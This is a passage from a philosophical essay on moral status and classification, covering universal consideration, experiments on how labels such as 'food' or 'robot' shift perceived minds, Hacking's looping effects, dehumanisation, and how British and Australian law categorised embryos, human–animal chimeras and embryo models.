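Birch's alternative is universal consideration, the view that people should attend to others of all sorts to find out what obligations, if any, they have to them. Suppose a child is anaemic because hookworms are feeding on blood in her gut, and a tablet will kill them. Under universal consideration, the doctor should attend to the worms as well as the child. She doesn't have to value them equally, so Birch can consistently say that the doctor should give the child the tablet.

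But he needs a reason to prefer the child to the worms. The obvious one rests on their properties, since the child can suffer, has plans and may live for another seventy years, while there is little evidence that a hookworm feels anything. The doctor's relationship with her patient doesn't fully explain the preference, because a vet who was treating a sick dog and had never met the child ought to prefer the child too. Goodpaster reaches the same result by saying that worms are considerable because they are alive, but that the child has much greater significance. He also has to explain what gives her that significance, so both of them have to compare what the two beings are like.

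People also often lack the time to consider each being individually. Health workers who give deworming tablets to whole schools at once, for example, cannot consider each worm. Birch allows for this, because he thinks philosophers' earlier work on criteria has produced useful rules for the ordinary consideration of various kinds of beings. The health workers can then follow a rule about parasites, as long as somebody is willing to reconsider it if new evidence appears. This is sensible, and it means people would still rely on classification in nearly all their decisions.

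Anthony Weston agreed with Birch that everything deserves consideration at the outset, but thought Birch expected things to reveal themselves too easily. Weston describes consideration as a practical invitation, which requires people to create conditions in which another being can respond. A dog that has spent two years in a small cage may cower from everyone who looks at it. Even a fair-minded visitor who observes it for an hour will learn very little about what it is like. She might learn more by sitting on the floor with her back to it every afternoon for a month.

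This is good advice about dogs. It identifies something that a quick classification can get wrong, and it gives people a reason to delay judgment while they improve the conditions for making it. Weston (2004), in *Multicentrism*, adds that philosophers should stop picturing a single moral circle that grows to include more beings. He proposes many overlapping circles, each with its own centre, and describes moral action as open-ended negotiation. Negotiation may fairly describe how a patient person and a nervous dog come to share a house. But the doctor cannot negotiate with a hookworm, and the child would lose a good deal of blood if she waited a month. She has to decide on the worm's behalf, and everything she knows about how her decision would affect it comes from knowing that it is a worm.

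## What labels do to perception and to the people labelled

A doctor learns a lot about a hookworm from knowing that it is a worm, but categories can also mislead. Psychologists can test part of the claim that labels do harm by giving people different labels for the same thing and seeing whether one label leads people to think less of it or treat it worse.

Most labels carry information, however, and people ought to respond to it. Someone who loses her appetite for a mushroom when she hears that it is a death cap is thinking clearly. The best evidence for the harm claim would therefore come from labels that carry no information about the quality people are judging.

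### An animal described as food

For *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) recruited 80 Americans online and told them about Bennett's tree kangaroo, which lives in Papua New Guinea. All participants learned that the animal was common and not in danger of extinction. One group read only this kind of background. Another read that storms often knock the animals out of trees and kill them. The other two groups read that local people eat tree kangaroos and cook them in ways that keep the meat tender. One of these groups was told that the local people hunted the animals, and the other that they only collected those that had died by falling. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how much the animal would suffer if harmed and how much it deserved moral treatment.

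People who had read that people in Papua New Guinea eat tree kangaroos thought the animal would suffer less. Whether the local people hunted the animals or picked them up dead made no significant difference, and reading about deaths in storms did not lower the ratings of suffering. The fact that people eat an animal is no evidence about what it can feel, so the lower ratings look like a distortion.

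The result for moral treatment is weaker. The food descriptions lowered these ratings slightly, but if they had made no difference at all, chance would still produce an effect this large about one time in ten. Bratanova and her colleagues then split the effect into a part that runs through perceived suffering and a remainder. In standardised units:

**−0.187 ≈ (−0.403 × 0.511) + 0.019**

The food descriptions lowered perceived suffering by 0.403, and each additional unit of perceived suffering was associated with 0.511 more units of moral concern. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect through perceived suffering, which was statistically significant and accounts for almost all of the descriptions' effect on moral concern. But the researchers varied only the descriptions, and participants gave both ratings in the same sitting, so some may have felt less concern first and then lowered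 their estimate of the suffering to match. Each group also had only about 20 people, and the descriptions contained recipes as well as a category.

A much larger experiment supports the finding about minds. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024), Jacobs, Wang and colleagues repeated two related studies that Brock Bastian and others had published in 2012. They showed 959 meat eaters pictures of a cow and a lamb, and told them that one animal would move to another paddock and the other would go to an abattoir. Participants rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, including pain, joy and planning, using a seven-point scale. The animal going to the abattoir averaged 4.66 and the other averaged 4.81.

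An animal's destination is no evidence about its mind, so this is a distortion too. With so many participants, the effect is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small, at 0.15 of a point. The standardised effect of 0.30 (0.40 in the original study) looks bigger because it measures the average difference relative to how much that difference varied between people.

Jacobs and colleagues did not ask participants how they would treat the cow or the lamb, but did ask how willing they were to eat 32 other kinds of animal. Participants were less willing to eat the kinds they thought had more of a mind. But people who credited animals in general with more of a mind were hardly less willing to eat them (a correlation of −0.06). Changing someone's opinion of a lamb's mind by a fraction of a point may therefore not change whether they eat lamb.

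### Robots and AI systems

An uninformative label is harder to find for a machine, because being a machine is relevant to whether something can feel. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 204 participants a photograph of a human, and told some of these people that it was an advanced humanoid robot. Those who believed this felt less comfortable about interacting with it. In later experiments, participants denied that such robots were conscious or could experience meaning, and their beliefs about the robots' lack of biological origins explained this.

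De Freitas and colleagues regard these judgements as a prejudice, since the robots were presented as matching humans in both appearance and mind. If participants accepted that description, they were inconsistent in denying the robots consciousness. But many may not have believed it, since a photograph and a few sentences are not much evidence that a machine is conscious.

Another of their experiments is closer to the one about tree kangaroos. When they described the robots as workers in hazardous environments, participants thought the robots less able to understand being harmed, and felt less moral concern for them. A robot's job seems irrelevant to its mind, just as a recipe is irrelevant to a kangaroo's. Even here, though, a participant might reasonably guess that engineers would leave the ability to understand harm out of a robot meant for dangerous work.

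Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did, while autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. A moral individualist would expect the effect on moral consideration, because people who think feelings matter give more consideration to something when they hear that it has feelings.

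Participants read about a single AI but answered the questions about moral consideration for AI in general, so one description affected their view of a whole class. This helps the harm claim, though neither description reliably affected which policies they supported. People also distinguish between AIs. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities, and gave different AIs noticeably different scores for mind and moral standing. Even so, they consistently judged AIs as a group to differ from other kinds of entity in how much they could think, feel and be wronged.

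### Hitting a toy robot

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, measured what people did as well as what they said. They asked 101 people to watch a small, insect-like toy robot. An experimenter then handed each person a mallet and told them to hit the robot. Some participants had first read about "Frank", a friendly robot who liked to play and whose favourite colour was red. Others had read that "this object" had been around the lab for a few months, had recently got out of the building and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest had read nothing. The researchers timed how long people hesitated and recorded each refusal as one second longer than the longest hesitation they had measured.

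People hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average before hitting Frank, 6.1 seconds before hitting the unnamed object with a history, and 3.5 seconds when there was no story. The two stories did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the name mattered. The stories also made a clear difference only when the robot had been lying still:

| | With a story | Without a story |
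|---|---|---|
| Motionless robot | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Moving robot | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |

Perhaps a description matters less once people can watch the thing it describes. Darling and colleagues suggest instead that the robot's simple movements disappointed people who had read the stories, or that some participants disliked anything that moved like an insect.

Darling said in an interview with Lalji (2015), *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, that highly empathic people responded "hugely" to Frank's name and backstory and that less empathic people did not care either way. The published results are more modest. When a motionless robot had a story, people who scored higher on a test of concern for others tended to hesitate longer, with a correlation of 0.37, but there was almost no correlation when it had no story. This still suggests that people were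 not merely reluctant to break something valuable.

Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, uses Darling's experiments to support the descriptive claim that a robot's moral standing depends on how people talk about it and to it. A delay of two or three seconds is too little evidence for this, because people may have felt sorry for the robot without thinking it had any claim on them. The stories also made people gentler, so descriptions can increase concern as well as reduce it.

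### Marking in and crossing out

How people sort entities can matter as well as the labels. In three studies reported in *Expanding the moral circle*, Laham (2009) asked some people to choose which entities belonged in the moral circle, the set of things that deserve moral consideration, and others to choose which to leave out. Those leaving entities out ended up with larger circles, probably because they didn't remove the doubtful cases and the other group didn't add them. The people who had left entities out then rated various outgroups as more worthy of moral treatment, which Laham attributes to their larger circles.

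This is a good test because whether people are asked to include or exclude entities is no evidence about the entities. If Laham's result also applies to legislators, an Act that covered every animal except those a minister removed would protect more species than Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act, which starts from a short list. But the people in Laham's studies lost nothing by leaving an entity in, whereas a minister would face pressure from the fishing industry to remove some animals.

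### People who learn what they are called

Tree kangaroos cannot read what people write about them. The philosopher Ian Hacking was interested in classifications that do reach the people they describe, and in what happens next. One of his own examples, in the essay *Making Up People*, is multiple personality:

1. Around 1970, after a few sensational cases, some psychiatrists began to diagnose patients as having more than one personality.
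2. Unhappy people heard about the diagnosis, and more of them began to show the symptoms.
3. The symptoms changed. The early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade, according to Hacking, the average was 17.
4. Psychiatrists revised their description of the disorder to fit these patients, and therapists started to look for more personalities.
5. New patients learned about the revised description, and some of them came to fit that too.

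Hacking called this a looping effect. The classification changes the people, so the experts have to change the classification, which then changes people again.

A psychiatrist who believes in the disorder could reply that doctors had been overlooking it. That might explain why diagnoses rose, but it explains less well why each patient had so many more personalities than before. Hacking's evidence is historical, though, and includes no comparison group of similar patients who had never heard of the diagnosis. Looping is also not always harmful. Doctors once classified homosexuality as an illness. Gay people took over the category, organised under it and campaigned against the diagnosis, and in 1973 the American Psychiatric Association voted to stop listing homosexuality as a disorder.

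A pig cannot accept or resent the label "livestock", so it can't take part in a loop of this kind. The label still changes pigs, because farmers breed the animals they classify as livestock to grow quickly. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi has argued on similar grounds that feedback between classification and what people classify is not confined to human beings. He is right, but the causes differ. The label affects pigs only through what farmers do, so if farmers treated them well, the word would make no difference to the pigs. By contrast, a woman whom doctors have labelled feeble-minded may go on believing it for years after she leaves the institution, even if everyone she meets is kind to her.

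Some human beings are closer to the pig's position in this respect. Hacking discussed children with severe autism, who may not understand the diagnosis. Their families and teachers do, and the children live with the results. If the comparisons Kittay objects to ever harm her daughter, it will probably be through the way other people treat her.

### Does the category come before the treatment?

In all these cases the label comes first, but people may also mistreat someone and then look for a category that excuses it. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, asked people to eat either dried beef or dried nuts and then to judge a cow. Those who had eaten beef gave the cow a lower moral status and felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general, although nobody had given the cow a new label. Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006)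 reported that people attributed less complex mental states to human victims when they believed their own group had caused the suffering.

Bratanova and her colleagues tried to remove this motive by choosing a tree kangaroo, an animal from a distant country that none of their participants had eaten or hurt. This was a sensible precaution, but most Americans eat meat, and people who want to excuse their own meat-eating may also want to excuse other people's. Testing vegetarians, as Jacobs and colleagues recommend, would help. If vegetarians also attributed less of a mind to a lamb when they learned that it was going to an abattoir, guilt about eating meat could not be the reason.

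Hankins, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern*, found that vegetarians and vegans credit most kinds of animal with greater mental capacities than meat eaters do. But they may have given up meat because they already thought so, so the comparison does not settle whether labels change perception. Studies of children also leave the cause unclear. Marshall and Wilks (2025) argue that young children are more inclined than older children and adults to extend concern to distant others. Learning adult categories might narrow that concern, but children learn adult habits, including what to eat, at the same time.

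Philosophers disagree about whether people who dehumanise others really see them as less than human. David Livingstone Smith holds that they do, and that they take these others for lesser creatures that only look human. He thinks that most people find it hard to kill other human beings, and that thinking of them as rats or lice weakens the inhibition. Kate Manne replies that people are often cruel to others because they see them as human. They may see a neighbour as a rival, a traitor or someone who has forgotten her place, none of which a rat can be. Soldiers who rape women to humiliate them assume that the women can feel humiliated. Manne thinks that people who call others vermin often use the word as an insult or a pretext, and don't believe it literally.

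Smith later argued that dehumanisers see their victims as both human and subhuman, and find them monstrous for that reason. This can explain why they humiliate their victims, but it also makes his theory harder to test, because evidence that a persecutor recognised his victims as human no longer counts against it.

In 2017 Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham published five studies which suggest that Smith and Manne are describing different kinds of violence. In surveys, people who attributed less of a mind to the victims were more likely to support harming them for some practical benefit, as in sweatshops or animal experiments, but no more likely to support violence they considered deserved, such as capital punishment. In experiments, dehumanising descriptions of strangers made participants more willing to harm them for money, but not for having behaved immorally. This fits Manne's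 point about punishment, because punishing someone who cannot understand what he did brings no satisfaction.

Rai and his colleagues also found that participants who imagined harming a stranger for money began to see the stranger as less human without any prompting, while those who imagined punishing a wrongdoer did not. So a dehumanising label can make it easier to harm someone for profit, and the prospect of profit can also lead people to apply the label. These participants only imagined hurting people, which is very different from taking part in a massacre.

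Historical records provide evidence from actual persecution, though it is harder to interpret. Alexander Landry and two colleagues (2022) counted words for mental states in Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945. In the years before the Holocaust, the propaganda attributed less and less mental experience to Jews, as Smith would predict. Once the killing had begun, it attributed more planning and intention to them, which fits Manne better. The early decline does not show that dehumanizing language came before persecution, because the Nazis had been dismissing Jews from their jobs, boycotting their businesses and beating them since 1933.

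### When the label is part of the law

The experiments measure questionnaire ratings or a few seconds of behaviour with a mallet in hand. They give fairly good evidence that labels can shift judgements a little, but much weaker evidence about behaviour. A legal category, by contrast, can change how officials treat someone without changing how anyone perceives her. For example, British scientists need no licence to experiment on crabs, even if they are convinced that crabs suffer.

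Even in law, the treatment often comes before the label. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that planters in the Americas turned to enslaved Africans because their labour was cheap, and that racism was a consequence of slavery, not its cause. Other historians have found plenty of earlier prejudice, so he may have overstated this. But the quasi-scientific theories of race that Clarke and Savulescu describe appeared long after the Atlantic slave trade began, so they can't have started it.

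A category that begins as an excuse can later do harm of its own. In 1662 Virginia made children slaves or free according to their mothers' status. A girl born to an enslaved woman there in 1700 was a slave from birth, before anyone had formed an opinion of her or done anything to her that they needed to excuse.

Carrie Buck's case followed a similar course. Her foster parents had her committed to an institution as feeble-minded after she became pregnant. She said that their nephew had raped her. The label gave the family a way to send her away, so the wish to be rid of her probably came before the diagnosis. But after the Supreme Court upheld its sterilisation law, Virginia sterilised thousands of other people, for whom a doctor's label was enough even if their families had no secret to hide.

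## How embryos, chimeras and embryo models were given categories

Virginia's doctors applied a category already in the statute book, but biologists sometimes create things that no statute covers. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived outside the body, was born in Oldham in 1978. Her birth showed that human embryos could live for a while in a dish, where researchers could study them, and Britain had no law governing such research. Since then biologists have also put human cells into animal embryos and grown stem cells into structures that closely resemble embryos.

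Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how science and law shape each other, uses the phrase "ontological surgery" for the way institutions often decide what a new entity is so that existing rules can apply to it. Courts sometimes do this with familiar things too. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court classified tomatoes as vegetables rather than fruit because it had to decide whether importers owed duty on them, and only vegetables were taxed. If Jasanoff's idea fits the new biological entities, we would expect institutions to decide what the entities are first, and the rules to follow from that decision.

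### The pre-embryo

In 1982 the British government asked a committee of sixteen people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules for in vitro fertilisation and embryo research. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee considered evidence from around 300 specialists and organisations, and 695 letters and submissions from the public. Its members disagreed deeply about embryos, and three opposed all research on them.

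The committee did not try to settle when a person's life begins. In its 1984 report, it called the answers to such questions "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements" (quoted in *The beginning of becoming a human*) and moved on to how people should treat embryos. An article in Prospect says the committee intentionally avoided the issue of the embryo's moral status, which is a little unfair, because nobody can recommend how long researchers may experiment on embryos without some view of how much embryos matter.

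Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, describes the meeting on 9 November 1983 at which the Warnock committee chose the primitive streak as the basis for a limit on embryo research. The streak is a thickened line of cells that appears about two weeks after fertilisation. Cells move through it to form the three layers from which all the tissues of the body develop. Under the limit, researchers could study an embryo for up to 14 days and would then have to stop, which in practice meant destroying it.

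The 14-day limit is older than this reason for it. An American ethics board proposed it in 1979, and according to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, the board was thinking of the stage when embryos finish implanting in the womb. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days to Warnock's committee, because early neural development begins then. The committee conceded that no stage of development was more important than another, but it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety.

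The 1984 report used the word "embryo" for all of this. The term "pre-embryo", usually credited to the American biologist Clifford Grobstein, entered British politics later, when embryo research was under threat. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped most of this research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College then set up a voluntary licensing body, which adopted "pre-embryo" for the first 14 days.

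Supporters of the term gave two biological reasons for it, one of which was twinning. Until about the time the streak forms, an embryo can split into twins, and two embryos can merge into one. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* therefore treats the streak as the first stage of an embryo's biological individuality. A person is one individual, so on this argument nothing that could still become two can be a person. But a flatworm that grows into two whole worms after being cut in half was still one worm before the cut. It would also be odd to think an embryo matters less because it may become two people.

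The other reason came from Anne McLaren, the embryologist on Warnock's committee. Most of the cells in the first two weeks go on to form the placenta and membranes, and the fetus develops from a small group of the rest. McLaren thought the embryo proper began with the primitive streak. This is a better reason for a new word, since biologists had been using "embryo" both for the whole structure and for the part that becomes a baby. But it concerns only how to divide up development, and people who agree with McLaren about the cells can still disagree about whether anyone may destroy them.

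Some critics who thought scientists had adopted the word "pre-embryo" to protect research did not oppose research themselves. David Davies, a former member of Warnock's committee, complained in *Nature* in 1986 that people were manipulating words. The molecular biologist Lee Silver, an enthusiast for reproductive technology, later wrote that fertility doctors had embraced the term for political reasons. First Things' *Politicizing Science* recounts a 1994 study of the parliamentary debates, "The Triumph of the Pre-Embryo", and condemns the term as a pretence that a human embryo isn't really an embryo.

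The timing supports the charge, but people can have a political motive for saying something true. Calling something a "pre-embryo" also doesn't establish that researchers may destroy it. That conclusion needs the further premise that pre-embryos matter less than embryos. In 1987 the Vatican rejected that premise without objecting to the word. Its instruction on human reproduction used "zygote", "pre-embryo", "embryo" and "foetus" as names for successive stages and gave all four the same ethical importance.

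In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law later that year. The Act does not use the term "pre-embryo". Under the Act, an embryo exists from fertilisation, and it is a crime to keep one in the laboratory once the primitive streak has appeared, which is legally presumed to happen within 14 days. The term "pre-embryo" may have made some MPs more comfortable voting for research, but other things had also changed since 1985. Days before the vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested to avoid inherited disease.

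The committee chose the limit first, scientists promoted the name afterwards, and Parliament enacted the limit without the name. Jasanoff's idea fits this history only loosely. The committee performed a kind of surgery when it divided a continuous process in two, but there were no existing rules to apply to the result.

The committee also held that embryos have a special status. *The "special status" of the human embryo in the United Kingdom* points to a gap between this language and a policy that promotes research in which embryos die. Richard Harries, an Anglican bishop, had argued that the two are consistent because an embryo's status is lower than a person's. The article replies that this intermediate status has no evident effect on actual decisions. It attributes a different view to Warnock, that the embryo has no status of its own and talk of special status accommodates the feelings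 of people who object to the research. An embryo would then have what Müller calls derived moral status, the kind he says his pencils have. This accommodates the objectors poorly, because they were asking Parliament to protect embryos rather than the objectors' feelings.

### Human–animal chimeras

A chimera is an organism with cells of different embryonic origins. By that definition, most people are probably chimeras. Pregnant women acquire cells from their fetuses, and this doesn't put the women's species in doubt. The name comes from the Greek monster with a lion's head, a goat's body and a serpent's tail, which may be one reason chimeras sound more alarming in newspapers.

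The chimeras that worry people are animals with human cells. In 2021 scientists injected human stem cells into macaque embryos, hoping to learn how to grow human organs in pigs. Another team put human brain organoids, small clusters of tissue that mimic parts of the brain, into the damaged brains of rats. The tissue connected to the rats' visual system and responded to flashing lights.

Robert and Baylis (2003), in *Crossing Species Boundaries*, asked why such research disturbs people. They doubted that the species boundary could explain it, since biologists use somewhere between nine and 22 definitions of "species" and have found no stretch of DNA that all human beings share and nothing else has. They were also unimpressed by appeals to disgust or to playing God. But people still rely on a fixed boundary between humans and animals when they decide what to eat and what to patent. Robert and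 Baylis suggested that chimeras are threatening for this reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People base the moral status of human beings on their being human. It makes no difference whether parents wanted an heir, a companion or a tissue donor for another child.
2. People let the moral status of an animal depend largely on human purposes, such as food, labour, research or companionship.
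3. These two ways of assigning moral status are incommensurable, so nobody can combine them.
4. A being that was part human and part animal would not clearly fall under either.
5. People would therefore not know what they owed it, and would start to doubt what they owe to humans and animals as well.
6. Many institutions depend on the distinction between humans and animals.
7. So there is a reason not to create such beings.

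Robert and Baylis did not endorse a ban. In the abstract of their later paper, *Revisiting Inexorable Moral Confusion About the Moral Status of Human–Nonhuman Chimeras*, they say they had sketched the original argument but not defended it. Other writers have still treated it as the leading objection to chimeras.

Premise 2 is more accurate about how people treat animals than about what they believe about them. Linder's veterinarian treats a pet rabbit differently from one that is a garden pest, but she can think it would be wrong to torment either. If she does, part of each rabbit's moral status doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, and the contrast with human beings is less sharp than the argument requires.

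Premise 4 is about beings that do not yet exist. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human/Non-Human Chimeras* (2009) observes that even the most thoroughly mixed chimeras it reviews were easy to classify as animals. It also questions premise 5, because most people would accept that a chimera had full moral status if it could reason and talk about its future, whatever its species. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* discusses McMahan's "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old child. It is hard to believe that we could treat it as an ordinary laboratory animal. A borderline case also need not undermine the general rule. The existence of intersex people, whom the word "brother" may or may not fit, makes nobody doubt that brothers are male siblings.

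Devolder, Rottman and colleagues tested the prediction in *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?* (2025). In one of their three studies, 182 British adults compared the moral importance of chimeras with that of an ordinary human or pig. A score of 4 meant "exactly the same", and higher scores meant the chimera mattered more.

| Part from the other species | Human with the pig part | Pig with the human part |
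|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4.06 | 4.25 |
| Liver | 4.04 | 4.21 |
| Brain cells | 4.05 | 4.66 |

Pig parts made no significant difference to participants' ratings of the humans. Human parts raised the pigs' ratings slightly, and human brain cells raised them most, perhaps because participants thought the cells might make a pig cleverer. In another study, 330 Americans read about rats implanted with human brain tissue. About three quarters rated such a rat as 0% human, and on average participants thought that animals with these implants should have the same rights as other animals. But they were noticeably less willing to eat bacon from a pig with human brain tissue, which may reflect squeamishness or some doubt.

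This is fair evidence that present-day chimeras don't confuse people much. It is weaker evidence about the chimeras that Robert and Baylis found most troubling, the ones that might reason, because the researchers told participants that the tissue was not expected to change the rat's cognitive abilities. In other online surveys, people have been somewhat more negative about human cells in animals' brains than about ordinary animal experiments, particularly when they thought the cells made the animal more human. People can also be wrong without being confused, for example if they confidently rate a talking rat as 0% human and go on experimenting on it.

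Even if chimeras caused confusion, many philosophers would deny that this is a reason not to create them. Robert and Baylis themselves recall that people once refused to count women and Black people as fully human. A warning then that equality would confuse existing relationships would have been correct, but a bad argument against equality. The encyclopedia's article applies the same reasoning to animals. It argues that the distinction between humans and animals, which chimeras threaten, helps to justify killing animals for food, and that if chimeras forced people to think again, the result would probably be moral progress.

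This reply shows that protecting the categories is not valuable in itself, but it is too optimistic about what would replace them. People who stopped thinking that being human guarantees full moral status might treat pigs better, or might treat people like Kittay's daughter worse. The reply also leaves out what happens to the chimera. Women who demanded the vote already existed and wanted the categories to change, whereas a scientist who creates a being of doubtful status will probably keep it in a cage while other people reconsider the categories.

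In *Reframing the Ethical Issues in Part-Human Animal Research*, Haber and Benham trace the confusion about part-human animals to the idea that human cells carry a human essence wherever they go, so that a mouse with human neurons has one body and two essences. In fact, cells respond to their surroundings, and a human cell may develop differently in a mouse. Once we drop the idea of essences, ordinary uncertainty remains about what the mouse can feel and do. This is still a serious moral problem, because researchers can resolve the uncertainty only after they have made the animal.

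Haber and Benham also object to names such as "a mouse with a human brain", which make it sound as if someone were trapped inside the animal. They prefer "a mouse with human-derived neural tissue", which is clumsier but leaves open what the tissue does. Their objection supports a modest version of the non-neutrality claim, because one common name for the animal suggests an answer to the moral question, but anyone can replace it with a description that doesn't.

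### Which rules apply to a mixture?

British law is a clearer case of ontological surgery. In 2006 scientists in Newcastle and London asked for permission to put human nuclei into cow eggs because human eggs were scarce. An American company had announced a similar embryo in 1998. About 1% of its DNA would have come from the cow, and Robert and Baylis wondered whether that was enough to make it an animal. They compared this with the American practice of classifying people with one-eighth Black ancestry as Black.

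Ministers at first called such entities "interspecies embryos". In 2008 Parliament settled on "human admixed embryos", extended the 14-day limit to them and prohibited anyone from placing one in a woman. The category covers several kinds of mixture, including any embryo with both human and animal DNA in which the animal DNA does not predominate. Parliament created a category and attached an existing rule to it, much as Jasanoff describes. Opponents, including Catholic bishops, objected to creating the embryos, not just to the name.

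Animals with some human cells mostly fit into existing categories. In Britain they count as animals under the law on animal experiments, as mice and monkeys do. In America, Stuart Newman, a biologist, and Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against biotechnology, tried to force a decision by applying to patent a wide range of human–animal chimeras. A patent would have let them stop other people from making the chimeras, and they hoped that a rejection would make the Patent Office explain where it drew the line between humans, who can't be patented, and animals, which can. The office rejected the application, partly because it included human beings, but never explained how to tell whether a chimera was a human being.

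American policy also treats mixtures of human and pig tissue differently depending on whether the body is a human's or a pig's. Piotrowska's *The Moral Ambiguity of Xenotransplantation* reports that surgeons in New York transplanted a genetically modified pig kidney into a patient in October 2025 as part of a clinical trial. Research on growing human organs in pigs was on an indefinite pause at the time. The patient is plainly a human being with a pig's kidney, and existing rules protect her. A pig with a human kidney would be just as plainly a pig, but researchers cannot be sure that the human cells would stay in the kidney, so they have a reason to monitor the pig's brain however they classify the animal.

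### Embryo models

In March 2021 researchers at Monash University in Melbourne published a method for turning adult skin cells into what they called iBlastoids. These closely resemble blastocysts, the hollow balls of cells that human embryos form in their first week. The method uses no egg or sperm, and a laboratory can make large numbers of iBlastoids for studying early development or testing drugs.

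Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) had to decide whether iBlastoids were embryos. As NHMRC (2023) explains, its licensing committee treated this as a matter of interpreting a statute, the Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002. The guidance that NHMRC now gives to researchers sets out the test. An entity is a human embryo if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It consists of human cells with a human nuclear genome, altered or not.
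2. It is discrete, so that someone could identify or count it.
3. It has the potential to develop at least as far as the stage at which the primitive streak appears.
4. It does not yet have features, such as limbs or a heartbeat, that show it is past eight weeks of development.
5. It arose from fertilisation or from some other process that starts the organised development of a biological entity.

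The committee found that iBlastoids met the definition, so the researchers needed a licence. NHMRC's *Embryo Research Licensing Committee Report to Parliament* records that they received one between September 2022 and February 2023. NHMRC's *Licence 309729* (2024), a later version, lets them look for other ways to make iBlastoids and derive stem cells from them. They may not grow an iBlastoid beyond the stage that an ordinary embryo reaches at 14 days. The committee judges that stage by the model's form and molecular features rather than by its age, because a model can skip stages or reach them at unusual times.

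This case fits Jasanoff's idea most closely. An institution decided what a new entity was so that an existing rule could apply. Some scientists thought the decision was a mistake because they regarded iBlastoids as models of embryos, not embryos. In Cosmos' *Ethics of making human blastocysts in a lab*, the stem cell researcher Megan Munsie warns that the legal definition of "embryo" differs from what most people understand by the word. She says many people confuse embryos with fetuses, and she would hate them to think that the research involved "baby farming".

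In 2023 the committee considered a different model, a gastruloid made by the method of Naomi Moris and her colleagues. It has the three layers of cells that form when an embryo passes the primitive streak stage, so in one respect it is more advanced than an iBlastoid. But it lacks some of the tissues that would form the placenta and membranes. The committee decided that it was not an intact conceptus and therefore not an embryo, and that researchers could make it without an embryo licence.

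McLaren had excluded the cells that become the placenta from the embryo proper, which for her began with the primitive streak. Under the Australian test, however, an iBlastoid is an embryo partly because it has those cells, and a gastruloid is not an embryo because it lacks them. Both positions fit the biological facts. McLaren was asking when a particular individual begins, while the Australian committee was asking whether the whole structure could keep developing.

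The committee also said that it had interpreted "organised development" to serve the public good by permitting research on incomplete structures, and that it was especially important that there be no prospect of sentience. So it used moral considerations to decide whether the gastruloid was an embryo, although a biologist could describe every cell in the gastruloid without them. This is some of the best evidence for the non-neutrality claim, but it concerns a word in a statute, which officials have to interpret in light of the statute's purpose.

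Countries can classify the same structure differently. In Scimex's *Expert reaction potential synthetic human embryos created* (2023), the lawyer Dianne Nicol noted a report that synthetic embryos would fall outside British legislation, and thought Australian law more likely to cover them because it defines embryos differently. This legal difference does not show that a synthetic embryo has a different moral status in each country.

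British courts had already interpreted the legal definition of an embryo broadly once before. The 1990 Act referred to embryos in which fertilisation is complete, so a campaigner argued that it didn't cover cloned embryos, which are made without fertilisation. In 2003 the House of Lords disagreed, because cloned embryos were so similar to fertilised ones that Parliament could not have meant to leave them unregulated. Judges could apply the same reasoning to a sufficiently complete embryo model, but they would have to decide how complete it must be.

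### Whole models and partial ones

In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, divided embryo models into two classes. Integrated models contain the cell types for both the fetus and its supporting tissues, and might in principle develop as a whole. Non-integrated models lack some of these cells. Researchers needed approval from a specialised review committee to work on integrated models, but usually only had to report work on non-integrated ones.

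The society abandoned this distinction in 2025. According to BioNews' *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended*, the society's recommendations cite a British code of practice in support of the change. One problem with the old classes is that a researcher can add missing cell types to a partial model until nobody is sure which class it belongs to. Under the revised guidelines, all three-dimensional embryo models need some oversight, a scientific justification and a planned end point. The guidelines also prohibit transferring a human embryo model to a human or animal womb, or growing one in the laboratory until it might be able to survive.

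Other scientists prefer to define an embryo by what it can become. In 2023 Nicolas Rivron and colleagues proposed that an embryo is a group of human cells which, with support from tissues that do the work of the placenta and womb, has the potential to form a fetus. This definition would cover cloned embryos as well as fertilised ones, and embryo models if they ever gained that potential. It also plausibly explains why a blastocyst seems to matter more than a piece of skin with the same number of cells.

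The direct way to test what a human embryo model can become is to put one in a woman's womb, which nearly everyone agrees would be wrong. Rivron and his colleagues therefore suggest looking at animals. If models made from monkey cells could grow into live, fertile monkeys, people should assume that similar human models might develop too. In 2023 researchers in China reported putting monkey blastoids into eight females. Three showed signs of early pregnancy, but the pregnancies soon ended. Regulators will have to decide how much success in monkeys is enough, and as with shrimps, this depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

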